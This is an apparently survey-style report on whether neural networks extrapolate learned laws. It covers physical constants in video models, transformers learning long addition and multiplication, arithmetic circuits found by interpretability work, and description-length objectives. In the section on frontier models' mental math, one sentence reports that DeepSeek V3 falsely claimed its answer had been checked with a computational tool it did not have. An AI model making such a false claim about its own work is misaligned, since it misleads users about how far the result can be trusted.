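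Wan also reproduced brief events poorly. When Li and colleagues trained it on a double pendulum and on a block that rocks on the floor, it captured the double pendulum's main frequencies and the block's slower rocking at larger angles. But a real block loses some angular speed each time it hits the floor, and the generated block lost at most 31% of the correct amount. An impact takes up very little of the training video, unlike a pendulum's restoring force, which acts throughout every swing.

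In these tests, the models could infer the pendulum's length from the image. In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) instead measured how well three older open models, without fine-tuning, followed requests for a particular physical constant. They asked for different strengths of gravity, bounciness or friction, tracked the generated object and calculated the value from its motion. This method recovered the correct values almost exactly on videos from a simulator.

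The requested acceleration had almost no effect on the models' output. In CogVideoX's clips, the falling object's acceleration depended mainly on the random seed, which sets the initial noise. With one seed, the acceleration was about 11.4 m/s^2 whether the request was for 5 or 15, and with another it was about 7.1. The object in such clips falls along a convincing parabola, so the motion follows the right form of the law with the wrong constant.

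This pattern doesn't fit two common explanations. If the models defaulted to normal gravity, every seed would give about the same value, and if they imitated the nearest familiar case, the value would follow the request within the usual range. But the requests came as text, so the models may have failed to connect the words with the motion. The evidence is also limited because many clips contained no motion clear enough to measure, and the simple drawn scenes were unlike ordinary video. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a study by Thozhiyoor and colleagues that used realistic scenes and newer models and found that objects generally fell too slowly.

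Errors of this kind are easy to miss when people judge one video at a time. Nishi, Tang and colleagues found a similar problem in models that generate paths of motion (*Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, 2026). Each path could look plausible, but the set as a whole had the wrong distribution of distance or energy. An engineer who chose training routes to set a robot's average power use could therefore get a different average from the trained model.

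Recent commercial video models also have difficulty with mechanics. *Apple-π* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 videos of falls, slopes, collisions and similar events. It tests whether a model can identify the objects and labels in a scene, select the right law and predicted state, and generate the motion. The best of five video models, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 out of 1 overall but scored only 0.315 for generating the motion. It also scored lower when a scene combined several laws, such as when an object slides down a slope and then flies off the end, because an error in the first stage changes the starting conditions for the next.

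The overall scores partly reflect factors other than physics, because the models had to write labels and formulas into their videos and another AI model judged some of the results. But GPT Image 2, which is much better at writing labels and formulas, showed the same gap between choosing a law and following it. It scored 0.824 for selecting and filling in the right formula and 0.406 for the motion, which it drew as a series of still images.

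This benchmark also tested two of the models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, in their versions without fine-tuning. They scored only 0.149 and 0.155 for the motion. These models learned how a pendulum swings from a few thousand videos, including details that the videos barely showed, but their general training had not made them reliable at elementary mechanics.

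## Addition and multiplication of long numbers in transformers

Most of the networks described so far received each number as a single quantity, but a language model receives it as text. The number 4517 is a row of four symbols, and before training nothing marks 5 as larger than 4. Experimenters test extrapolation by using numbers with more digits than those in the training data, so the model has to repeat a familiar procedure more times than it did in training. Success on these longer numbers is called length generalization.

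### Columns and carries

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0, and let a_k and b_k be the two digits in column k. School addition finds the answer digit c_k and the carry r_k as follows:

c_k = (a_k + b_k + r_(k−1)) mod 10

r_k = 1 if a_k + b_k + r_(k−1) is at least 10, and 0 otherwise.

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, and column 0 receives no carry. For 4,517 + 2,486, the column sums from right to left, including carries, are 13, 10, 10 and 7, so the answer is 7,003. For 4,513 + 2,486, they are 9, 9, 9 and 6, so the answer is 6,999. Changing the last digit of the first number from 7 to 3 changes every digit of the answer.

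A transformer normally writes the answer from left to right, one token at a time, so it has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. In principle it can do this without working through the columns in turn. The carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9. There is a carry if those digits add up to 10 or more, and none otherwise. Two random digits add up to 9 only 10% of the time, so long chains of carries are rare in random data. A network that used only the four columns to the right of each digit would get at least 99% of random 100-digit sums right. Training on random sums therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn the full rule, and a high test score on them doesn't prove that it has.

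Long chains of carries are not a problem if the network writes the answer from right to left. It can recover the last carry from the previous column's two digits and the answer digit it has just written. (If the two digits add up to 9 and the answer digit is 0, a carry came in and another goes out.) Each new digit then depends on only those three digits and the two in its own column, however long the numbers are. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that just reversing the output improved accuracy and reduced the number of examples needed.

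The network still has to find those five symbols. A transformer combines information from different positions through attention, which takes a weighted average of the contents of all earlier positions. Attention alone takes little account of order, so designers usually give each token a position embedding, a list of numbers that marks its place. If no training example has a 21st digit, the embedding for that place keeps its random starting values, much as the weights from the tenth digit did in Marcus's experiment.

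Longer inputs also dilute attention. Each digit's attention weight is proportional to exp(s), where s is its learned matching score. If the right digit scores 5 higher than each of the others, it receives 79% of the total weight among 40 digits but 43% among 200.

### Early failures

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" They compared ordinary notation with one that adds a place-value marker after each digit, so that 832 becomes "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". After 1,000 training examples, the model's accuracy with ordinary notation was zero on sums of five digits or more, while its accuracy with the markers was nearly 100% on sums of up to 15 digits.

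They then trained models on numbers of up to 50 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60 digits, most of which had exactly 60. The table gives the percentage of sums each model got exactly right. When the training numbers also had up to 60 digits, every model scored at least 99.8%.

| Weights in the model | Answer written left to right | Answer written right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.4 | 0.0 |
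| 220 million | 86.2 | 0.0 |
| 770 million | 44.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 98.8 | 97.4 |

The largest model's success depended on training with long numbers. After training on up to 15 digits, the three larger models scored zero at 20 digits. More data didn't help beyond a certain point. Accuracy on the longer numbers varied by 20 to 40 percentage points depending on the random seed used to generate the training data. In many runs, this accuracy began to fall while accuracy inside the training range stayed at 100%.

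In one wrong answer, a model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits skipped part of the sequence when given two 60-digit numbers. It wrote the first 23 place markers correctly, omitted the next ten, and then continued in order to the units. Nogueira and colleagues saw the same skipping across model sizes and lengths. The skips in the middle of answers don't fit their initial suspicion that models writing from right to left did worse because they stopped at a familiar length.

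Multiplication proved harder than addition. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right when simply asked for the answer. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million small multiplications. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The result was the same with training on fully written-out working, and with 60 passes through the question-and-answer data, which cost $50,000.

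The wrong answers often had the right first and last digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, and the first depends mostly on their first digits, so a network can get both right without doing the whole calculation. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match fragments of calculations seen in training instead of applying a general method.

They also argue that errors compound. If each step independently has a 0.999 probability of being right, a 1,000-step calculation is right only 37% of the time. This is a serious problem for a model with a fixed error rate, but the argument doesn't show that training can't lower that rate.

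### Telling the network which column it is in

If the network can't keep track of which column a digit belongs to, labeling the columns should help. One method puts a letter before each digit. Written from right to left, 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9, and the network can line up the digits by matching letters. These hints double the length of the answer, and they don't work reliably. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which some random starts led to near-perfect addition at 100 digits and others to 0% accuracy at 90.

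McLeish and colleagues moved the labels into the position embeddings. In their Abacus embeddings, the units digits of all the numbers share one embedding, the tens digits share the next, and so on. During training, the labels started at a random value between 1 and 100, the same for every number in a batch. A 20-digit number could have labels 1 to 20 in one batch and 100 to 119 in another. Training therefore covered every label up to about 120, although no number to be added had more than 20 digits.

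The models trained for one day on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums written from right to left. On sums longer than those in training, with up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy. A looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers repeatedly, reached 99.1%. Some models could add 120-digit numbers, six times as long as those they trained on. The best earlier method had reached two and a half times the training length.

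The random starting point turns part of the extrapolation into interpolation, because every label in the test has already occurred in training. The sines and cosines that Aguilar and colleagues supplied for a periodic curve had a similar effect. The network still has not learned to use labels beyond the trained ones, which limits the method. The method also solves only the problem of position. On multiplication, McLeish and colleagues reached near-perfect accuracy only within the training range, which went up to 15 digits.

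Without such help, models still usually fail. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) compares six architectures that were all perfect on sums of one to eight digits. At 32 digits, they got only 15% to 17% of the answer's tokens right, even when given the correct earlier digits. Random guessing among ten digits would score 10%. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary transformers also struggle with longer binary sums unless they receive index hints. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), going far beyond the training length reliably remains hard even with careful tuning.

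### Written steps and self-made examples

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it writes a token. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use each one as input for the next step, so the total number of steps can grow with the size of the problem.

This helps only if every step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) prints one model's working for 983 × 43. The model split the factors into hundreds, tens and units and got all six partial products right, then had to add them in a single step:

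36,000 + 2,700 + 3,200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 42,269.

It wrote 43,992. Its accuracy on multi-digit multiplication was 0.0%, because the format never let it add two terms at a time.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used a model's own answers to train it on longer numbers. Their method relies on the fact that a model trained on numbers of up to n digits can often handle n + 1. They trained a small transformer without position embeddings on 2 million sums of up to 16 digits, written right to left. They then had it answer 50,000 sums with 17 digits, added those answers to the training data, and trained it further. They repeated this with 18 digits and beyond, each time adding the answers without checking them. The model reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits.

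On harder tasks, self-training needs a way to filter out wrong answers, since a model that learns from them produces worse ones in the next round. On left-to-right addition, self-training collapsed within ten rounds. The wrong answers were usually too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer clearly shorter than the longest in its batch. A model that started with sums of up to 10 digits then stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits. For multiplication with written steps, they also trained five models in parallel and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of the new training data from 31% to 93.3%. The models started with factors of up to five digits and eventually multiplied ten-digit numbers perfectly.

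Neither filter uses the true answers, so the short sums and the network's own bias must have been enough to support 100-digit addition. Missing data are therefore an unlikely cause when ordinary training on similar sums fails. The researchers did supply the important knowledge that longer problems follow the same rule and that the model should be trained on them in small steps. The earlier caveat also applies to the score on left-to-right addition, because a network that looked back only four columns would do at least as well on random 70-digit sums.

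### Why multiplication resists training

In long multiplication, every digit of one factor meets every digit of the other. If s_k is the sum of all products a_i b_j with i + j = k, then

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1), c_k = ĉ_k mod 10, r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 12 × 34, the sums are s_0 = 2 × 4 = 8, s_1 = 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 and s_2 = 1 × 3 = 3. The middle column leaves 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 408. With longer factors the middle columns become much harder. For two four-digit numbers, s_3 is a sum of four products, and the carries are no longer just 0 or 1. In 9,999 × 9,999 the largest is 35.

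Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits written from right to left. It got about 81% of the individual digits right, but less than 1% of the full answers. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, and never learned the four digits in between. A 12-layer network did no better.

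Two changes to the training each solved the problem for the same small network. In the first, the examples initially included all the intermediate steps, and the researchers removed a few more after each pass through the data until only the question and the answer remained. The network then got every test product right without writing any steps. The second change used no written steps but added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for representing the running total ĉ_k at each digit, which raised accuracy to 99%.

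This is an unusually clear case of a training failure. The network could express the solution, since it learned it under two other training methods. The standard network got only about 1% of its own training examples right, so the problem wasn't in moving from familiar examples to new ones. Bai and colleagues conclude that the standard network settles into a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. Size may matter more than their 12-layer test suggests, though, since they also cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights that reached 95%.

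Accuracy can depend heavily on how the digits are formatted. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of four-digit numbers, using ordinary loss and answers written from left to right. A single run without spaces between the digits got 1% right, while three runs with spaces got 89%, 80% and 78%. The space probably helps by giving the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent the previous one, but the researchers haven't yet separated this effect from the benefit of having more positions for computation. When they let the model write out its steps, it reached 100%.

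None of these experiments tested longer numbers than those in training. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) did, using a different kind of network and a different layout. The product of the digits a_i and b_j of two binary numbers goes in row i and column j of a grid. At every step, each value moves one cell diagonally towards the first column, where the cells keep the remainder after division by 2 and pass the carry to the next cell. A network with 321 weights learned this step from examples with factors of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in the tests.

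The layout explains most of this success. A cell in the first column never holds more than 3, because it receives at most 1 from its own remainder, 1 as a carry and 1 from the diagonal. A multiplication of any length therefore involves the same few local situations as a short one, and the network, which takes only a cell and its neighbours as input, never has to extrapolate. Rounding after each step also removes small errors before they can grow. Transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly on small grids but failed when they had to repeat it on larger ones. Wei attributes this to how attention weights change with input size.

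Wei concludes that the dependence on distant digits comes from the usual layout, not from multiplication itself. The experiment supports this and shows that gradient descent can learn an exact rule that works at every tested length. But Wei provided the partial products, the grid, the restriction to neighbouring cells and the correct result of each training step, so only one small piece of the procedure remained to be learned.

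### Algorithms and patchworks inside trained networks

Test scores alone can't show how a network calculates, so interpretability researchers try to find out by examining its internal values and altering them to see how the answer changes.

The most complete success is modular addition, in which the numbers run from 0 to P − 1 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. With P = 113, for example, the sum of 55 and 71 is 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on some of these sums. It soon fit the training examples perfectly but did badly on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rose sharply, a delayed improvement called grokking.

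By then the network had placed each number a at an angle wa on a circle, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It added the angles with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Each possible answer c then received a score in proportion to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The network did this for a few values of k at once and added the scores, so that the right answer stood out clearly from its rivals.

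The network learned this short algorithm, including its sines and cosines, without being given it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in how efficiently they use weights when training penalises large weights. But the task can't test extrapolation to new numbers, because it has only 113, each with its own symbol and its own learned place on the circle. A 114th symbol would have no trained place. The network found a short rule for a finite table, which is different from extending a rule beyond its data.

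Researchers have also found recognisable algorithms in transformers that do ordinary arithmetic on numbers of a fixed length. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds n-digit numbers and verified its whole algorithm, including rare cases. Bai and colleagues found that their successful network computes products of pairs of digits, stores them at earlier positions, and retrieves the ones it needs for each digit of the answer.

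The network that Satariyan and colleagues trained represents the carry into each column as an angle on a ring, at the space just before the digit. To test whether the network uses this value, they copied the internal state at that space from one multiplication into another with the same column sum but a different carry. For one of the middle columns, the answer digit changed by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases. Because the column sums matched, the test can't distinguish a state that holds the carry from one that holds the total of sum and carry, but both quantities are part of the algorithm. Most of the remaining wrong digits were off by exactly 1, as a slightly wrong angle would produce.

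Large language models that learned arithmetic from general text seem to calculate in a less orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems whose numbers each fit into one token. About 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule of thumb. In the calculation 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Others respond to patterns such as both numbers being odd. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because enough of these neurons support it. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the most important neurons to such types, and they call the whole set a "bag of heuristics". None of these heuristics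 would extend to a range that no neuron covers.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a more orderly account of similar models, including two of the same ones. The models represent numbers from 0 to 99 in a form that resembles a helix. It combines a straight line, which tracks the size of the number, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models appear to add by combining the helices of a and b into the helix of a + b, much as Nanda's network adds angles. Replacing a number's internal state in GPT-J with the fitted helix recovered about 86% of the original state's effect on the answer.

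The two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism at different levels. A neuron that responds to a range of results, or to results with a certain last digit, could plausibly help read an answer off a helix. But the helix describes the models' behaviour only approximately. An exact version would never make a mistake, but GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. GPT-J's representation also changes abruptly at 100, where three-digit numbers begin. So even if the algorithm is short, it covers a limited range of numbers and doesn't work column by column.

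In 2025, Anthropic's report *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. It used the method of *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces parts of a network with more interpretable components and follows their influence on one another. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another determines its last digit, and together they give 95. The second path works like a lookup table. According to a review of the report, one of its components responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. Splitting the problem this way is efficient, but unlike column addition, it has no step that repeats for each additional digit.

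Researchers have not settled how these findings fit together, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still lists a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. The training data are a likely reason for the difference between small and large models. Satariyan and colleagues point out that ordinary text contains many short sums and few long ones, so it never forces a model to learn a systematic carry procedure. A network trained only on long products benefits much more from learning one.

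### What frontier models can do

By late 2026, frontier models have proved major open theorems and can write and run programs. A model that runs code can multiply numbers with thousands of digits exactly with one line of code, and this is the practical way for a user to do it. A correct answer obtained this way is evidence that the model chose the right program, but not that its network can multiply.

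Models have also become much better at arithmetic with written steps. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check, uses seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35. In May 2025, no model was credited with solving the hardest problem, but its answer key contained a rounding error, so the check could have counted a correct answer as wrong.

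These scores don't measure what the models can do in a single pass. In *are llms any good at mental math*, an earlier edition of the check, the models split the factors into parts, multiplied those and added the results. (DeepSeek V3's output also included a false statement that the answer had been confirmed with a computational tool, which the model did not have.) Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 81 single-digit products, plus the additions. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the 81 products alone would all be right only 92% of the time, so consistent success requires a much lower error rate. Errors do compound, as Dziri and colleagues described, but with better models this matters only at lengths well beyond three digits.

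However, these models didn't have to discover the method, because their training text explains long multiplication many times. When they write out the steps, they apply that method to small, familiar problems. Transformers trained from scratch on sums and products are a more direct test of this report's question. They had large amounts of exact data, but usually learned something that worked only at the lengths they had seen. They did much better when researchers labelled the columns, rewarded the running total, or raised the length one digit at a time, all of which rely on prior knowledge of how the procedure works.

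A frontier model can state the rule for multiplication and write a correct program for it, even if it relies on rough estimates and a lookup table when it quickly adds two-digit numbers.

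## Whether training can be made to prefer the short law

Failure outside the training range doesn't by itself show that gradient descent doesn't favour short descriptions. A ReLU network can't express x^2, so its wrong answer at x = 10 is not evidence about which functions training prefers among those the network can express. Better evidence comes from networks that can express the short law and have enough data to single it out. Even then, training may have missed the law because it was hard to reach rather than because another function had a lower loss. One way to separate these possibilities is to start a network at the exact solution and see whether it stays there during training.

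### What the training loss leaves out

The description length L(H) + L(D | H) is the length of a two-part code, with one part for the rule and one for its errors. For 150 values of x^2 on [−3, 3], stated to three decimal places and with the inputs already known, listing the values directly takes about 13 bits each, or 1,970 bits in all. The rule x^2 takes three symbols, perhaps 15 bits, and leaves no errors to encode.

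A ReLU network with twelve hidden units has 12 input weights, 12 biases, 12 output weights and one output bias. At 32 bits each, these 37 numbers take 1,184 bits. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of this size on 150 points, and it had an error of 0.052. Correcting errors of up to 0.05 in either direction takes another 6.7 bits per point, or about 1,000 bits. The total of roughly 2,180 bits is longer than the plain list.

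The 1,184 bits are an upper limit, since the weights may not need so much precision. The approximation used earlier for polynomials, half of log2(150) bits per weight, gives only about 130 bits for the weights, and the network then does compress the data. But the whole description is still about 75 times as long as the one that uses x^2, and each new data point adds another correction.

Gradient training minimises only the second part. If the data contain normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the errors take

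L(D | H) = Σ (y_i − f(x_i))^2 / (2σ^2 ln 2)

bits, apart from a constant. This is the squared loss multiplied by a fixed number. Nothing in the loss corresponds to L(H), so a weight of 0.7310586 costs no more than a weight of 1, and 1,200 units cost no more than twelve. With noise of 0.1, an error of 0.05 at every point adds only 27 bits over 150 points. Most of the difference between the network and x^2 is then in the length of the rule, which the loss ignores.

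Practitioners often add a penalty on the weights, either the sum of their absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2). These penalties measure the size of a weight rather than the number of bits needed to write it down. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234, which are 1/10 and 1,117/50,000 as fractions. A code that writes out the sign, numerator and denominator needs about 13 bits for the first and 57 for the second, yet the L2 penalty on the first is 20 times as large.

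Gradient descent can't minimise description length directly. Under the same code, moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.5001 lengthens its description from about 9 bits to 57. The total length jumps up and down with tiny changes in the weights, so its slope gives no useful direction. The penalties that push arithmetic units towards −1, 0 and 1 avoid this problem, but only by assuming in advance which few values are simple.

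### Why a causal law should be short

Janzing and Schölkopf turn the postulate that the shortest description of several variables describes each causal mechanism separately into an inequality. Suppose X causes Y, and let P(X) be the distribution of the cause and P(Y | X) the mechanism that produces the effect. With K for Kolmogorov complexity, and apart from a constant,

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

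The right side describes the same data in the reverse direction. It is usually longer because P(Y) and P(X | Y) both depend on the cause and the mechanism, so their descriptions repeat some information.

The weather stations in Austria and Switzerland show why the causal description is shorter. Describing both countries in the causal direction takes two distributions of altitude and one rule that gives temperature from altitude. The reverse direction takes two distributions of temperature and two different rules that give altitude from temperature. A learner that minimised description length should therefore store the temperature rule once and be able to apply it to a third country. This prediction depends on the postulate, and on a practical code that comes close enough to Kolmogorov complexity.

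A short law can also be non-causal, as Kepler's ellipses were. To describe one planet's motion in a known plane, Kepler's account needs five numbers: the ellipse's length, width and orientation, the period, and the starting point. Newton's account also needs five: two for the starting position, two for the starting velocity, and one for the star's pull. For ten planets, Newton's account needs only 41 numbers because the planets share a star, but Kepler's also needs only 41 because of his third law. Newton's account is clearly shorter only when the data also include things like falling apples, tides and the pull of planets on one another. A learner that saw only planetary paths could compress them very well and still end up with ellipses, as Liu and colleagues' long-context transformer apparently did.

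### Networks evolved for description length

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, minimised description length with a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm makes random changes to a population of small recurrent networks, such as adding a unit or altering the numerator of a weight, and tends to keep the networks with the shortest total descriptions.

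In one task, the networks read strings of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb, and predicted each next symbol. Predicting where a string ends requires counting. The larger training set had 500 strings with n up to 22, and the test used every n from 23 to 1,023. The evolved network made no mistakes on the predictable symbols. It has one hidden unit, whose value rises by 1 for every a and falls by 1 for every b. The string ends when the value returns to zero. The network is so small that the researchers could prove it correct for every n.

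They also trained ordinary recurrent networks by gradient descent, in 84 configurations. The best got 99.8% of the predictable symbols right, but a network that kept predicting b and never predicted the end of a string would get the same score.

Another evolved network learned binary addition from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. It got all 62,500 larger test pairs right, compared with 79.4% for the best ordinary network, and a proof shows that it adds numbers of any length correctly. It finds each carry by halving the column's total and rounding down. However, rounding down was one of the functions available to the genetic algorithm but not to the ordinary networks.

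Lan and colleagues ran a fairer test of the objective on the counting task, keeping the genetic algorithm and changing only what it minimises. The errors in the table are average bits per symbol, and the lowest possible average on the test strings is 0.258. An infinite error means the network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred.

| Quantity minimised | Hidden units | Connections | Training error | Test error |
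|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 126 | 299 | 0.373 | infinite |
| Errors and L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.376 | 0.553 |
| Errors and L2 | 6 | 33 | 0.375 | infinite |
| Description length | 1 | 7 | 0.381 | 0.258 |

Only the network with the highest training error learned the rule. The others fitted accidental features of the training strings, such as how often each length occurred.

The drawback is that the search takes a lot of computation. Each run evolved a population of 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations, so it tried about 3 billion candidates, in this case to find a network with one hidden unit. On harder tasks the search fell short. One involved strings with two kinds of brackets, which require remembering the order in which the brackets opened. The best evolved network had a total description length of 148,497 bits, but the researchers had built one by hand that did better on the objective,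 at 147,804 bits.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) compares these evolved networks with LSTMs and with networks with added memory. The evolved networks generalised significantly better from small amounts of data, but the comparison covers only artificial languages of this kind.

### Starting from the exact solution

An LSTM can also count exactly, by adding 1 to a memory cell for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. Its gates, which control what enters and leaves the memory, have sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1. To keep the count from decaying, some gates must stay almost exactly at 1, which requires large weights.

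Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built such an LSTM by hand, with three hidden units and gate weights based on the number 127. They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, on strings with n up to 21. The best one counted correctly up to n = 72. They had selected it by its loss on strings with n from 22 to 71, which may be why it failed just past that range.

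The ordinary loss was 0.358 for both the exact network and the best trained one, so it did not favor exact counting. A network trained without early stopping reached 0.357. With even the weakest L2 penalty tested, the lowest loss near the exact network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one, because the penalty squares the large gate weights. Description length favored the exact network, at 3,920 compared with 5,880 for the trained one, because a large weight such as 127 takes few bits to write.

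This evidence covers one language and random slices through weight space, so better or worse networks may exist elsewhere. The researchers also chose 127 over 128 because its code is shorter, which slightly favours their network.

Abudy and colleagues extended the test to six artificial languages. They started a genetic algorithm from networks that solved each task perfectly, and let it change the networks' weights and structure. The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's test error exceeded the best possible value. Small negative values can occur because the test set is finite.

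| Task | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

When the search could change only the weights, the methods differed much less. On the first two tasks, every method stayed within 0.2% of the best possible value, so much of the advantage of description length on those tasks came from preventing the networks from growing.

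Abudy and colleagues started gradient descent at the exact solutions for the three tasks whose exact networks have usable gradients. With L1, L2 or no penalty, training also moved the weights away from the exact solution, and performance on the test set got worse. The networks already had the short rule, so the difficulty of finding it can't explain the result. The experiment could not include description length because it has no gradient, so the results don't show that gradient descent would succeed with a better objective.

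Minimizing description length didn't always preserve the exact network either. For two kinds of bracket, the search replaced a perfect network of 579 bits with a slightly wrong one of 327. Encoding the training data took only 9 more bits with the wrong network, so its total description was shorter. If that difference grew in proportion to the data, the training set would have to be about 29 times as large before the exact network gave the shorter total. A learner that prefers short descriptions therefore still needs enough data to favor the exact law over a simpler approximation.

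### A frequency that training often missed

Aguilar and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could find a period on its own. The correct label at position t in a sequence depended only on t mod P, the place within a repeating cycle of length P. A fixed random table assigned one of 256 labels to each place. The training sequences covered four cycles, and the test covered the next two. For P = 64, the periodic rule is clearly shorter, since its table takes 64 × 8 = 512 bits, while a separate label for every training position takes 2,048.

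When the networks received a sine and cosine with the correct period, their average error in the test cycles was at most 0.2% across three architectures and four values of P. In another version, the frequencies started at random values and training adjusted them. With four adjustable frequencies, the networks fitted the training cycles perfectly, but their average errors beyond those cycles ranged from 7.4% to 99.6%.

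These averages combine runs with sharply different results. For a transformer with P = 64, the average over three runs was 66.7% and the standard deviation was 47.1, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. Training could find the period, as it could sometimes find the right weights in a NALU, but the training error didn't show whether it had.

A related test used 100 random starts on a periodic function of four inputs. Networks with adjustable frequencies had an average error of 0.434 outside the training range, worse than the 0.361 for a network with no sines or cosines. Their frequencies started anywhere between 0.1 and 10, while the correct value was 1. With the exact frequencies, the error was 0.009. A wave with a slightly wrong frequency can fit a limited range about as well as waves with nearby frequencies, so many poor solutions probably lie between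 the start and the right answer. Unlike the drift away from exact networks, this failure could be entirely due to training not finding the right answer.

### Evidence that networks already prefer simple functions

Several studies find that networks have a strong bias towards simple functions even without a penalty on program length. *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2019) examines small networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Such a network has only 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes everything it does, and there are about 3 × 10^38 such strings.

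The researchers found that networks with random weights computed some functions vastly more often than others, and that the common ones had low complexity. If every function were equally likely, such a network would almost certainly compute one with no visible pattern. Far more settings of the weights compute a given simple function than a given complicated one, so random weights, and probably trained ones too, are likely to give a simple function.

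The number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a weak preference for simplicity would be outweighed by the many complicated alternatives. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* that networks' bias towards simple functions is strong enough to offset this growth. When they weakened the bias by changing the random starting weights, networks generalised less well on simple targets.

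These results count against the broad claim that gradient-trained networks have no preference for simplicity. They also help explain why networks with far more weights than examples predict well inside the training range. But in a domain of 128 inputs, the test inputs are only new combinations of familiar digits, so these tests don't measure extrapolation of the kind needed to predict the value at x = 10 after training on [−1, 1].

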